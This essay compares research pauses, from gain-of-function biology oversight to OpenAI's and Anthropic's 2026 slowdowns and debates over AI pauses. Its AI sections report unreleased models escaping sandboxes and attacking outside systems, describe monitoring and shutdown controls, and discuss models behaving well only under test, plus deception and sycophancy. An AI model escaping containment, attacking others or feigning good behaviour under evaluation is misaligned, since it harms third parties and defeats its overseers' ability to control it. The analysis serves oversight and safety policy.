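The low number does not prove that the framework failed, because a framework that deterred the most dangerous experiments would also produce few reviews. When a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided that a proposal would need the panel's review, it could let the researchers remove the risky part instead. Other researchers may never have applied. But outsiders could not tell deterrence from neglect, because HHS published so little about what it had examined. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define its terms more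 consistently and tell the public more about who reviewed proposals and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

The benefits of the research also remained uncertain. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. No one had conclusively tied an outbreak to the research. One expert was sure it had caused COVID-19, but the other seven could not name an outbreak that had definitely come from it.

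Reform was slow even when officials wanted it. The advisory board began discussing new rules in January 2020 but put the discussions aside so that members could work on the pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023). The board made its proposals in early 2023, and the White House issued a new policy in May 2024. The policy combined oversight of dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, and gave universities a year to prepare.

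### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had written plans and procedures for it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the federal policy on overseeing risky biological research. Agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was finished. The order also set a 90-day deadline for new rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and a 180-day deadline for a strategy for governing research done without federal money.

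This pause therefore began by setting aside completed preparation. It may also have weakened oversight while it lasted. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such research within two days and began suspending existing grants that summer. The choice of grants pleased almost no one. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and NIH had flagged another 172. Forty organisations signed a letter, led by the American Society for Microbiology, saying that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. (ASM, as the society is known, noted that this research already received a high level of scrutiny.)

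People who wanted tighter controls thought the list left out too much, since hardly any of the suspended projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report dangerous projects, and that dozens of studies on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list. Ebright is a longstanding opponent of this research and was guessing at the staff's motives. But if the list was even roughly as lopsided as both camps believed, the pause delayed a lot of fairly safe work and little of the work that had prompted it.

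The definition may be partly to blame. The order covered seven kinds of outcome, including making a germ resistant to useful treatments, if the research could have "significant societal consequences". Tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, so a cautious official could easily have flagged their grants.

### Ten months late

The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until the agency let him go in August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. OSTP was also writing the administration's AI policy, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was busy with disputes over vaccines. Ebright thought the document could have been quite short, with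 a clearer definition and some means of enforcement.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out on 20 July 2026. The work took 441 days instead of the 120 allowed. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. An independent body must first review any project that might fall into the banned category, normally within 90 days.

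The policy clearly improves on the 2017 framework in one respect. Scientists must now state in writing whether each proposal could count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say could not. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. If officials enforce this, risky projects should be much less likely to go unnoticed. But scientists may avoid useful work near the boundary, which is hard to locate. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to an extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that the government should pay for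 safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Publishing the policy did not end the pause. The 2025 order had suspended the research at least until the policy was complete, but the policy keeps the suspension in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. NIH confirmed in a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that flagged projects would stay paused until then.

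The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, though another part of the policy gives agencies until mid-January 2027 for the guidance. As of early December 2026, no announcement of either is readily available, and the suspension is probably still in place. Research without federal money remains largely outside the policy. Officials were supposed to have a strategy for it by November 2025, but the July document provides only for a working group to explore the options.

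### Why the first pause went faster

Berg's group had an easier problem in some ways. Recombinant DNA was a new technique that few laboratories could use, so a pause disrupted little work, and its risks turned out to be small. By 2014, flu and coronavirus researchers had careers, staff and long-term grants that depended on the work. They also disagreed with their critics about whether some experiments should be done at all, a dispute that better containment cannot resolve.

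Who had to wait probably mattered too. In 1974 the scientists who gave up their experiments also organised the meeting and drafted the statement, so every month of delay held up their own research. In 2025 a tuberculosis researcher with a suspended grant could do nothing to hurry OSTP, and the officials who missed the deadline had no grants at stake. Flu researchers in 2012 were in between. They could lift their own halt, and eventually did, but they depended on governments for rules and money.

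This suggests giving the work to the people whom the pause hurts, but they will want to finish quickly and may settle for weak rules or, as critics said of Asilomar, leave out the awkward questions. The 1976 guidelines turned out to be too strict rather than too weak, which is reassuring, but NIH officials wrote the final version, and the threat of legislation and lawsuits gave everyone a reason to be careful. A fairer arrangement might make delay a problem for the officials too. If the 2024 policy had taken effect automatically when OSTP missed its deadline, universities would have had working rules from September 2025, and anyone in government who disliked those rules would have had a reason to finish better ones on time.

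## OpenAI's and Anthropic's slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work so that their safety measures could catch up. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in the autumn, and Anthropic delayed a large training run by at least six weeks. Like the biologists who postponed their DNA experiments in 1974, the companies' staff had to do the work that would let them resume. OpenAI's engineers got a lot done around the first pause, but their safeguards failed again less than five weeks after the company described them.

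### What training involves

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train one in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which usually takes months on many thousands of specialised chips. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model then attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program. Software or people grade each attempt, and training adjusts the model to score higher.

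Running a model to get output from it is *inference*. RL requires a lot of inference because a model has to attempt a task before anyone can grade the result. Many tasks involve running code or using other tools, so the model can take actions during training as well as write text. Engineers therefore keep it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should stop it from reaching anything outside. Staff also test new models and use them in their own work, often before public release.

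A company can stop any one of these activities and carry on with the rest. It can halt RL while its researchers run smaller experiments, or delay a pretraining run while they improve its methods. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing some of their work, but said "neither is stopping".

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, some of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped their sandboxes and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

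On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold at that point. The company wanted to do smaller training runs and tests first, to get more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the model would behave as intended.

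According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any development over safety before this two-week pause. Its own rules committed it to pause if a model reached a "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in early August its staff concluded they could not rule this out for Astra, an upcoming model. But Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) dates the start of the two-week pause to late July. If that is right, OpenAI paused before its rules required it to, though the rules may help explain why the largest run stayed on hold.

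Much of the work was security engineering. Engineers put stronger sandboxes around jobs that run untrusted code and cut the riskier jobs off from the internet. They designed the controls so that a single breach would not be enough to escape the sandbox. They also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent access rights.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring too. It had already been watching its main RL runs and the models its staff used, but not every training or inference job that involved tools. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each piece of text it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that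 one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the job.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a training programme that would have taken 20 weeks could take up to 24, so monitoring might slow the company more than its two-week pause did. OpenAI could make up the difference with more chips, and the extra computing needed varies a lot between jobs. Still, a permanent safeguard like this is also a slowing measure, and its effect continues for as long as it is in place.

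OpenAI also reported work on *alignment*, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It was applying its main techniques at more stages of training, for example to make models more honest about what they had done and less likely to exploit flaws in the grading. This was mostly a wider use of methods the company already had. OpenAI promised to publish more about its alignment research soon.

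Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for engineers to move them to the more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first, which made sense because delaying that research too would have cut off learning by exposure.

The purpose of the pause is harder to establish because OpenAI announced it after it had ended. OpenAI explained the purpose in the same document that listed what staff had done.

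### The second pause

OpenAI's containment failed again on 20 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Kahn concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient, which seems right, since OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its controls. But the company seems to have stopped the models on the day of the failure, so it may have improved more at responding than at containing them.

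This time OpenAI said during the pause what would end it. Training would resume once the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more *red-teaming*, in which people or models attack a system to find its weak points. This test was much clearer than the "more evidence of alignment" OpenAI had wanted before its largest run, but it was also narrower, since closing one gap doesn't show that there are no others. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had passed.

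On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Operators in other dangerous industries already write them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that OpenAI should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities in AI models are hard to predict and nobody can yet make the argument as rigorously as for aviation or nuclear power.

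The guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

1. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the first team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.
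4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

If someone later finds a flaw that might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case. The automatic pause is a real change from August, when the rules relied on staff to stop a job. Giving each senior reviewer a veto also makes it easier to stop a run than to start one. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

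OpenAI described further safeguards on 18 November. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. A separate system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the plans. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI also requires a review before its staff can use a research model in their work, and another before the public can use it.

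### Anthropic's delay

In February, Anthropic softened an earlier promise to pause development if its models reached certain abilities (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). After OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails already prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had changed position by the autumn. In September, he called for slower growth in what AI models can do, so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). "We must make wise use of the time we gain," he added. In a second essay on 30 November, he still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

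Anthropic took several steps of its own at the same time. It moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted this. The company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. (Anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.)

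Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff who normally work on pretraining, RL and inference would move to projects such as alignment. Existing models stayed available to customers.

Anthropic also began a trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). AI models now do some of the research that leads to their successors, so the wait gives the company two weeks to study a new model before that model influences the next one.

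Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Holding back a release protects the public from misuse for a while, but it doesn't by itself slow research, because the company's staff can still use the model.

### How much time Anthropic's steps bought

Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It probably is for a company competing to have the best model. But starting one run late may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, so the time bought could be much less than six weeks.

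The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the difference with a computer model of AI progress (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

| Step | Main assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | It stays in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
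| 60–90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

Amodei has proposed the 60–90-day wait as a legal requirement for frontier companies.

By this estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay gains only about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, probably mainly because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. A run that starts in January can use what they learned in November and December, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

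A wait before using each new model can do more because it applies every time. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster, but they wait 14 days to use it. In that time they do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the model, so they lose 2.3 days. After six such models they have lost two weeks. If a later model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days in a single wait. The delay therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is when people worried about losing control of AI would most want it.

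Both estimates for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. The trial Anthropic has promised would gain much less than two weeks if it ended after a few models. The proposed law would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, while the AI Futures Project assumed that every small improvement would have to wait. A company could probably avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

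The figures are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on a model of how quickly AI will come to speed up its own development. Nobody has yet been able to check that model against the full process. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, which gives him some reason to present smaller steps as small. But it doesn't take a precise model to see that, if research continues, a late start to one run will delay progress by far less than six weeks.

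If dangerous AI were otherwise a year away, slowing preparation by less than 1% would cancel out three extra days. Anthropic's delay is therefore useful mainly if it speeds up preparation, and moving 100 people to security and alignment may do that. If 500 people were already working on them, two or three more days would add 1,000 to 1,500 person-days, while 100 extra people for six weeks would add 4,200.

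Anthropic could have reassigned these staff without a delay, but the delay made them easier to spare because they would otherwise have been preparing and running the training. Someone who builds training systems can probably help secure them within days, but may need much longer to become useful in alignment research, where the next experiment often depends on the result of the last.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

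OpenAI had strong reasons to improve its security whether or not it paused. Its models had attacked another company, and it could not rule out that Astra was capable of serious cyberattacks. It was also already monitoring some of its training. The case for pausing during the work is that engineers were rebuilding the systems the models ran on, and leaving the models running in the meantime would have been risky. The pause also gave researchers a reason to get the repairs finished, because they couldn't train their models.

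The pauses may have ended too soon. The September failure happened after training had resumed, and the second pause added only 11 days. OpenAI described its offline training environment and faster stop system seven weeks after that pause ended. It is unclear when engineers completed each part, but some of this work may well have happened while models were training. If so, good security engineering did not always require a pause, though pausing still prevented the most capable models from doing harm until engineers had closed a known gap.

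I think the work would probably have happened without the summer pause, just weeks later. Having it sooner could still be worth a lot if the next failure would otherwise have come in those weeks, but that is a much smaller achievement than solving a problem that researchers had previously failed to solve.

The tasks suited a short pause because engineers knew roughly what a stronger sandbox or a wider monitoring system had to do, and several teams could work on different parts at once. Little of what OpenAI reported was basic research into why models behave badly or how to tell whether a more capable one is trustworthy. The September guidelines call for experiments to find the causes of serious misbehaviour, but many of those require running models, and researchers couldn't run the most capable ones while all inference on them was stopped. This mattered little over eleven days, but anyone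 planning a longer pause would have to deal with it.

### What outsiders could check

Nearly all the evidence about what the companies built comes from the companies themselves. Both want customers, investors and governments to believe that they are careful, and Anthropic announced its delay only 11 days after first selling shares to the public. Their accounts may still be true, and OpenAI's admission that its first repairs had left a gap is more credible than a list of successes because it was embarrassing. But outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI meets its 30-minute target, or how often its monitoring misses something.

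Evidence emerged in September that OpenAI's public account might be incomplete. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence of another possible incident on the weekend of the second failure, and OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when Kahn was writing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's restructuring promises, questioned how quickly staff had resumed training after only partial repairs. State attorneys general had obtained commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions of this kind. The review argued that OpenAI's nonprofit, which kept control over those decisions, must answer for how staff handled the incident.

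Other critics doubt that either company's standards are high enough. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will draw competitors into a "race to the top" on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's own idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and objected that the company also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Lifland welcomed the waiting period as practice for a longer one but thought making AI very safe would take many years of slowdown, not a few weeks.

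Anthropic's delay should be easier to judge than OpenAI's first pause, because Anthropic stated the delay's purpose before it ended. The company has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could compare the security of the company's weights before and after the six weeks and count how many of the 100 staff actually moved. It will be harder to establish whether alignment improved, because the model the work is supposed to make safer doesn't exist yet.

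## Would alignment research speed up during a longer AI pause?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short and mostly produced better security. People who want a pause of a year or more usually want it for alignment research, which is much harder to plan than security work. A pause would give researchers more time, but it could also change how much they get done each month. Companies could move staff and chips from building new models to making existing ones safe. But researchers would also lack the better models they could otherwise have studied and used as assistants.

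Whether alignment research would speed up depends heavily on what the pause stops. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause wants companies to stop training new models but keep running the ones people already use. Researchers would then keep everything they had on the day the pause began, whereas a ban on all AI research would leave them with far less.

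### Would researchers have anything left to learn?

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. The argument has four steps:

1. People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they need to test it, notice what goes wrong and correct it.
2. During a pause, researchers could test ideas only on models no more capable than the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4.
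3. Those models already behave so well that researchers have little more to learn from them about alignment.
4. Alignment research would therefore stall until the pause ended.

Belrose also pointed to the field's history. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments on simple systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later said its efforts had failed. Belrose thought some ideas from that period had misled people for years because nobody could test them.

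Progress since then had come from work on real models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This made models better behaved and much more useful. Belrose concluded that researchers may be unable to make much progress on alignment while capabilities are not advancing.

The third step looks weaker now than it once did. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned than it already was, but the escapes at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that researchers still have plenty to learn. Some people compare aligning future AI using today's models to making jet airliners safe while everyone still flies propeller planes. Supporters of a pause reply that today's models still fail, often for reasons researchers can't explain.

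The years before 2020 are also a poor guide to a pause. Very few people worked on alignment then, and they had little money or computing power, so a lack of people could explain the slow progress just as well as a lack of capable models. Anthropic alone is now moving many more staff to alignment, and they can study models far more capable than anything available in 2019. Some alignment research is also serial, so extra time helps even if nobody gets a better model.

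Belrose's second step is still a serious problem for failures that appear only in more capable models. A future model might recognise almost every test and behave well only during tests. Researchers can train a weaker model to imitate this, but can't be sure the imitation resembles the real behaviour. A pause would therefore help most with failures that today's models already have.

### If AI systems do the research

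In 2023 Belrose treated models mainly as something to study, but by 2026 they were also doing some of the research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, built a case for slowing down around this in a March 2026 essay. His argument is roughly as follows:

- Making each new generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI systems do most of the work.
- Without enough time at some stage, people could build AI that kills or disempowers everyone.
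- Human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to do enough in the few years that a pause could realistically last.
- A pause should therefore let AI systems continue alignment research, with enough chips to run them, and include a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough.

Carlsmith wants developers to pass a safety check at each new level of capability. He doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment for good during a single long pause, after which companies could race again.

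He doubts that a pause could last for decades, mainly because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. By one estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose one developer ignores the pause and has a share $s$ of the leader's computing power. At that rate, it will match the paused leader after

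$$8 \log_2 \frac{1}{s} \text{ months}.$$

This takes 27 months with 10% of the leader's computing power and about four and a half years with 1%. A pause might slow such progress by leaving fewer people and chips for capability research, but AI researchers working in secret might speed it up.

People who don't trust AI systems to do alignment research would need a much longer pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think today's researchers aren't intelligent enough to solve alignment, would use the time to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects this approach to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Detailed computer simulations of human brains could work much faster once they existed, but Carlsmith thinks they are still a long way off, and by one estimate fewer than 500 people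 work directly on them.

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa also expects AI systems to do most of the research in a late pause, and he concludes that managing the pause well matters more than its length. If more than half of all resources go to safety and AI could make research over ten times faster, he thinks progress depends mainly on how capable an AI people trust enough to use and how well they understand its findings. Kwa would rather have one year under Buck Shlegeris, who leads a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, than three years under the average head of an AI company. He thinks good management could make research more than ten times as fast, while making a pause ten times as long would take immense political effort.

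Kwa illustrated the choice with three imaginary models. The last two columns of this table extend the example to a project that would take people 40 years without AI.

| Model | Speed-up | Risk of catastrophe per year of use | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Agent-3 | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Agent-4 | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

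Kwa's figures are invented, but they illustrate how the length of a pause still matters under good management. With four years, a manager can finish the project at less than a sixth of the risk they would have to accept with one year. A better manager could therefore make more use of a long pause.

One critic expected AI to become dangerous before it could even double the speed of the most important safety research. Kwa replied that models' research skills were improving faster than their behaviour was getting worse. Kwa's reply came before OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026. The escape makes the reply less reassuring but doesn't refute it, because those models may also have been much better researchers than earlier ones.

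### What AI researchers can do so far

The best evidence that AI can do useful alignment research comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten failures in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

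This partly answers Belrose, since the agents made progress on models much weaker than the best available. But people had already worked out how to measure each failure, so an agent could try something, check the score and try again. Nobody has a similar way to score whether a much more capable model would stay trustworthy in a situation it had never encountered.

AI models are worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which scored near or below the 50% expected from random guessing.

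With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Random guessing would land at least as far from 50% as the best model did about one time in thirteen. The gap between the models and people is much harder to explain by chance, and the newer models had apparently not closed it. If the gap persists, AI agents in a pause could generate proposals far faster than people could sort the good ones from the bad.

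OpenAI's own figures also suggest that AI does some research tasks much better than others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

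Even a high success rate can mean a modest speed-up. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the work and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes

$$\frac{1}{1 - f}$$

times as fast. With $f$ at 46%, that is 1.9 times. If assigning and checking the AI's work takes people another 15% of the original time, the speed-up falls to about 1.4. The tenfold speed-up in Kwa's argument requires AI to take over 90% of the work, which would have to include some of the judgement that models currently lack.

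This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's 46% covers tasks that staff chose to hand over, and much of the company's research isn't about alignment. AI can also help people with tasks it can't finish alone. Since the success rate doubled in seven months, researchers could have much better assistants in a pause that starts a year later.

### Twelve months early or twelve months late

The timing could matter a lot. Suppose dangerous AI is 36 months away, and AI assistance makes alignment research twice as fast for the first 24 months and ten times as fast for the last 12. Suppose also that companies keep 10% of their staff and chips on safety. If one unit is the work that 10% would do in a month without AI assistance, researchers complete 48 units in the first two years and 120 in the third, or 168 in total.

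A 12-month pause could come either at the start or just before dangerous AI arrives. In a late pause, people might trust the newest models to do research, or they might use only older ones that make research four times as fast. The table shows the extra units researchers complete because of the pause.

| Pause | AI speed-up | 10% of resources on safety | 50% of resources on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
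| Early | 2 times | 24 | 120 |
| Late, older models only | 4 times | 48 | 240 |
| Late, newest models | 10 times | 120 | 600 |

An early pause in which companies move half of their resources to safety achieves as much as a late one in which they move none. This probably overstates the benefit of moving staff, because newcomers need training and some tasks can't use more people. If output rises only with the square root of staff and chips, the early pause produces 54 units instead of 120, and the late one produces 268 instead of 600.

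The late pause has no advantage for an experiment that has to run for ten months, however fast an AI can write the code for it.

The main argument for pausing early is that a late pause may never happen, because nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous. If companies would move half their resources to safety during either pause, a late pause is worth 600 units and an early one 120, so pausing early is better only if the chance of stopping in time later is below one in five. If people would use only the older models during a late pause, that threshold rises to one in two.

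Some people who favour waiting think a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can help with the research. They would choose an international pause in two years over one now. They also worry that an early pause would use up the willingness to pause later.

An early pause might also delay dangerous AI by less than 12 months. A commenter on Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* pointed out that progress may partly catch up once a pause ends, so that powerful AI arrives later but after a shorter critical period. Better chips are one reason. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years, or growing about 32% a year, and most proposals for a pause don't cover chip research.

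Suppose catching up shortens the final 12 months in the example to six, so researchers lose 60 units from the period when AI helps them most. An early pause with 10% of resources on safety adds only 24, leaving them with 132 units instead of 168. With 50% on safety they end up with 228, so the early pause still helps if companies move enough people to safety.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

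The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked how long people should wait before launching AI far more capable than themselves. He compared them to a patient with heart disease deciding when to have a risky operation. Surgeons may become more skilled if the patient waits, but the disease could kill the patient first. Similarly, safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, but every year people die of diseases that superintelligent AI might have cured. Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive now.

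In the simplest version of the model, a launch today would kill everyone with probability $p_0$, and research reduces this risk by a fraction $g$ each year. People die at a rate $m_0$ of 2.5% a year before the launch, because they have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch the rate falls to $m_1$, or 1 in 1,400, which is about that of a healthy 20-year-old today. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

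$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right), \quad \text{where } r = -\ln(1 - g).$$

If the formula's result is negative, they should launch at once. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as another year of research saves more people from an AI catastrophe than die of other causes during that year.

If the initial risk is 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about four years, because the risk soon becomes low. If research reduces it by just 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. So faster research can justify a longer pause or a shorter one, depending on how fast it was to begin with.

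Bostrom then let the pace of research vary. He expected a "safety windfall" once *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, exists but nobody has released it. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it as an assistant. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would slow again. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses these rates:

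| Period | Length | Reduction in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | Up to 20 years | 5–10% |
| Just after AGI exists | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5–10% |
| After that | No limit | 2% |

At these rates, a 12-month pause removes 5 to 10% of the risk if it happens before AGI exists, and about 43% if it starts when AGI arrives. The later pause would cut a 50% risk to about 28%. A second year removes only 12 to 15% of the remaining risk.

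In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 10% a year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts about four months. The best pause is about 16 months for a 50% risk and nearly five years for a 99% risk.

The best pause lengths in Bostrom's scenarios shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Many are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed pace of research drops. He chose the periods and rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. The rates also depend only on the date, so the model can't show what would happen if a company moved half of its staff to safety or managed them badly.

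The model also assumes that AGI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. But keeping an unreleased system to study can be dangerous too, as OpenAI found. Suppose this risk is 5% a year, the figure for Agent-4 in Kwa's example. The first year of a pause still looks worthwhile, because it reduces a 50% launch risk by more than 20 percentage points. The second year reduces it by only 3 or 4 points, less than the 5% risk of keeping the system.

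When Bostrom also let people choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan was often to get there sooner and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50% and research reduces it by 5% a year, the best plan is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 16 months.

Carlsmith disagreed with counting only people who are alive now, and called leaving out future generations morally glaring. He also thought Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% was too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. With that rate, the nine-year wait in the simplest version becomes about 20 years. Carlsmith's figure is better for a pause of a few years but too low for a wait of decades, because people become more likely to die as they age.

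Carlsmith argued that a delay remains worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. The lower figure is his rough estimate of the yearly risk of other catastrophes that could destroy humanity's future, and the higher one is close to the average person's yearly chance of dying. He thought research could easily reduce the risk by this much for at least a few years.

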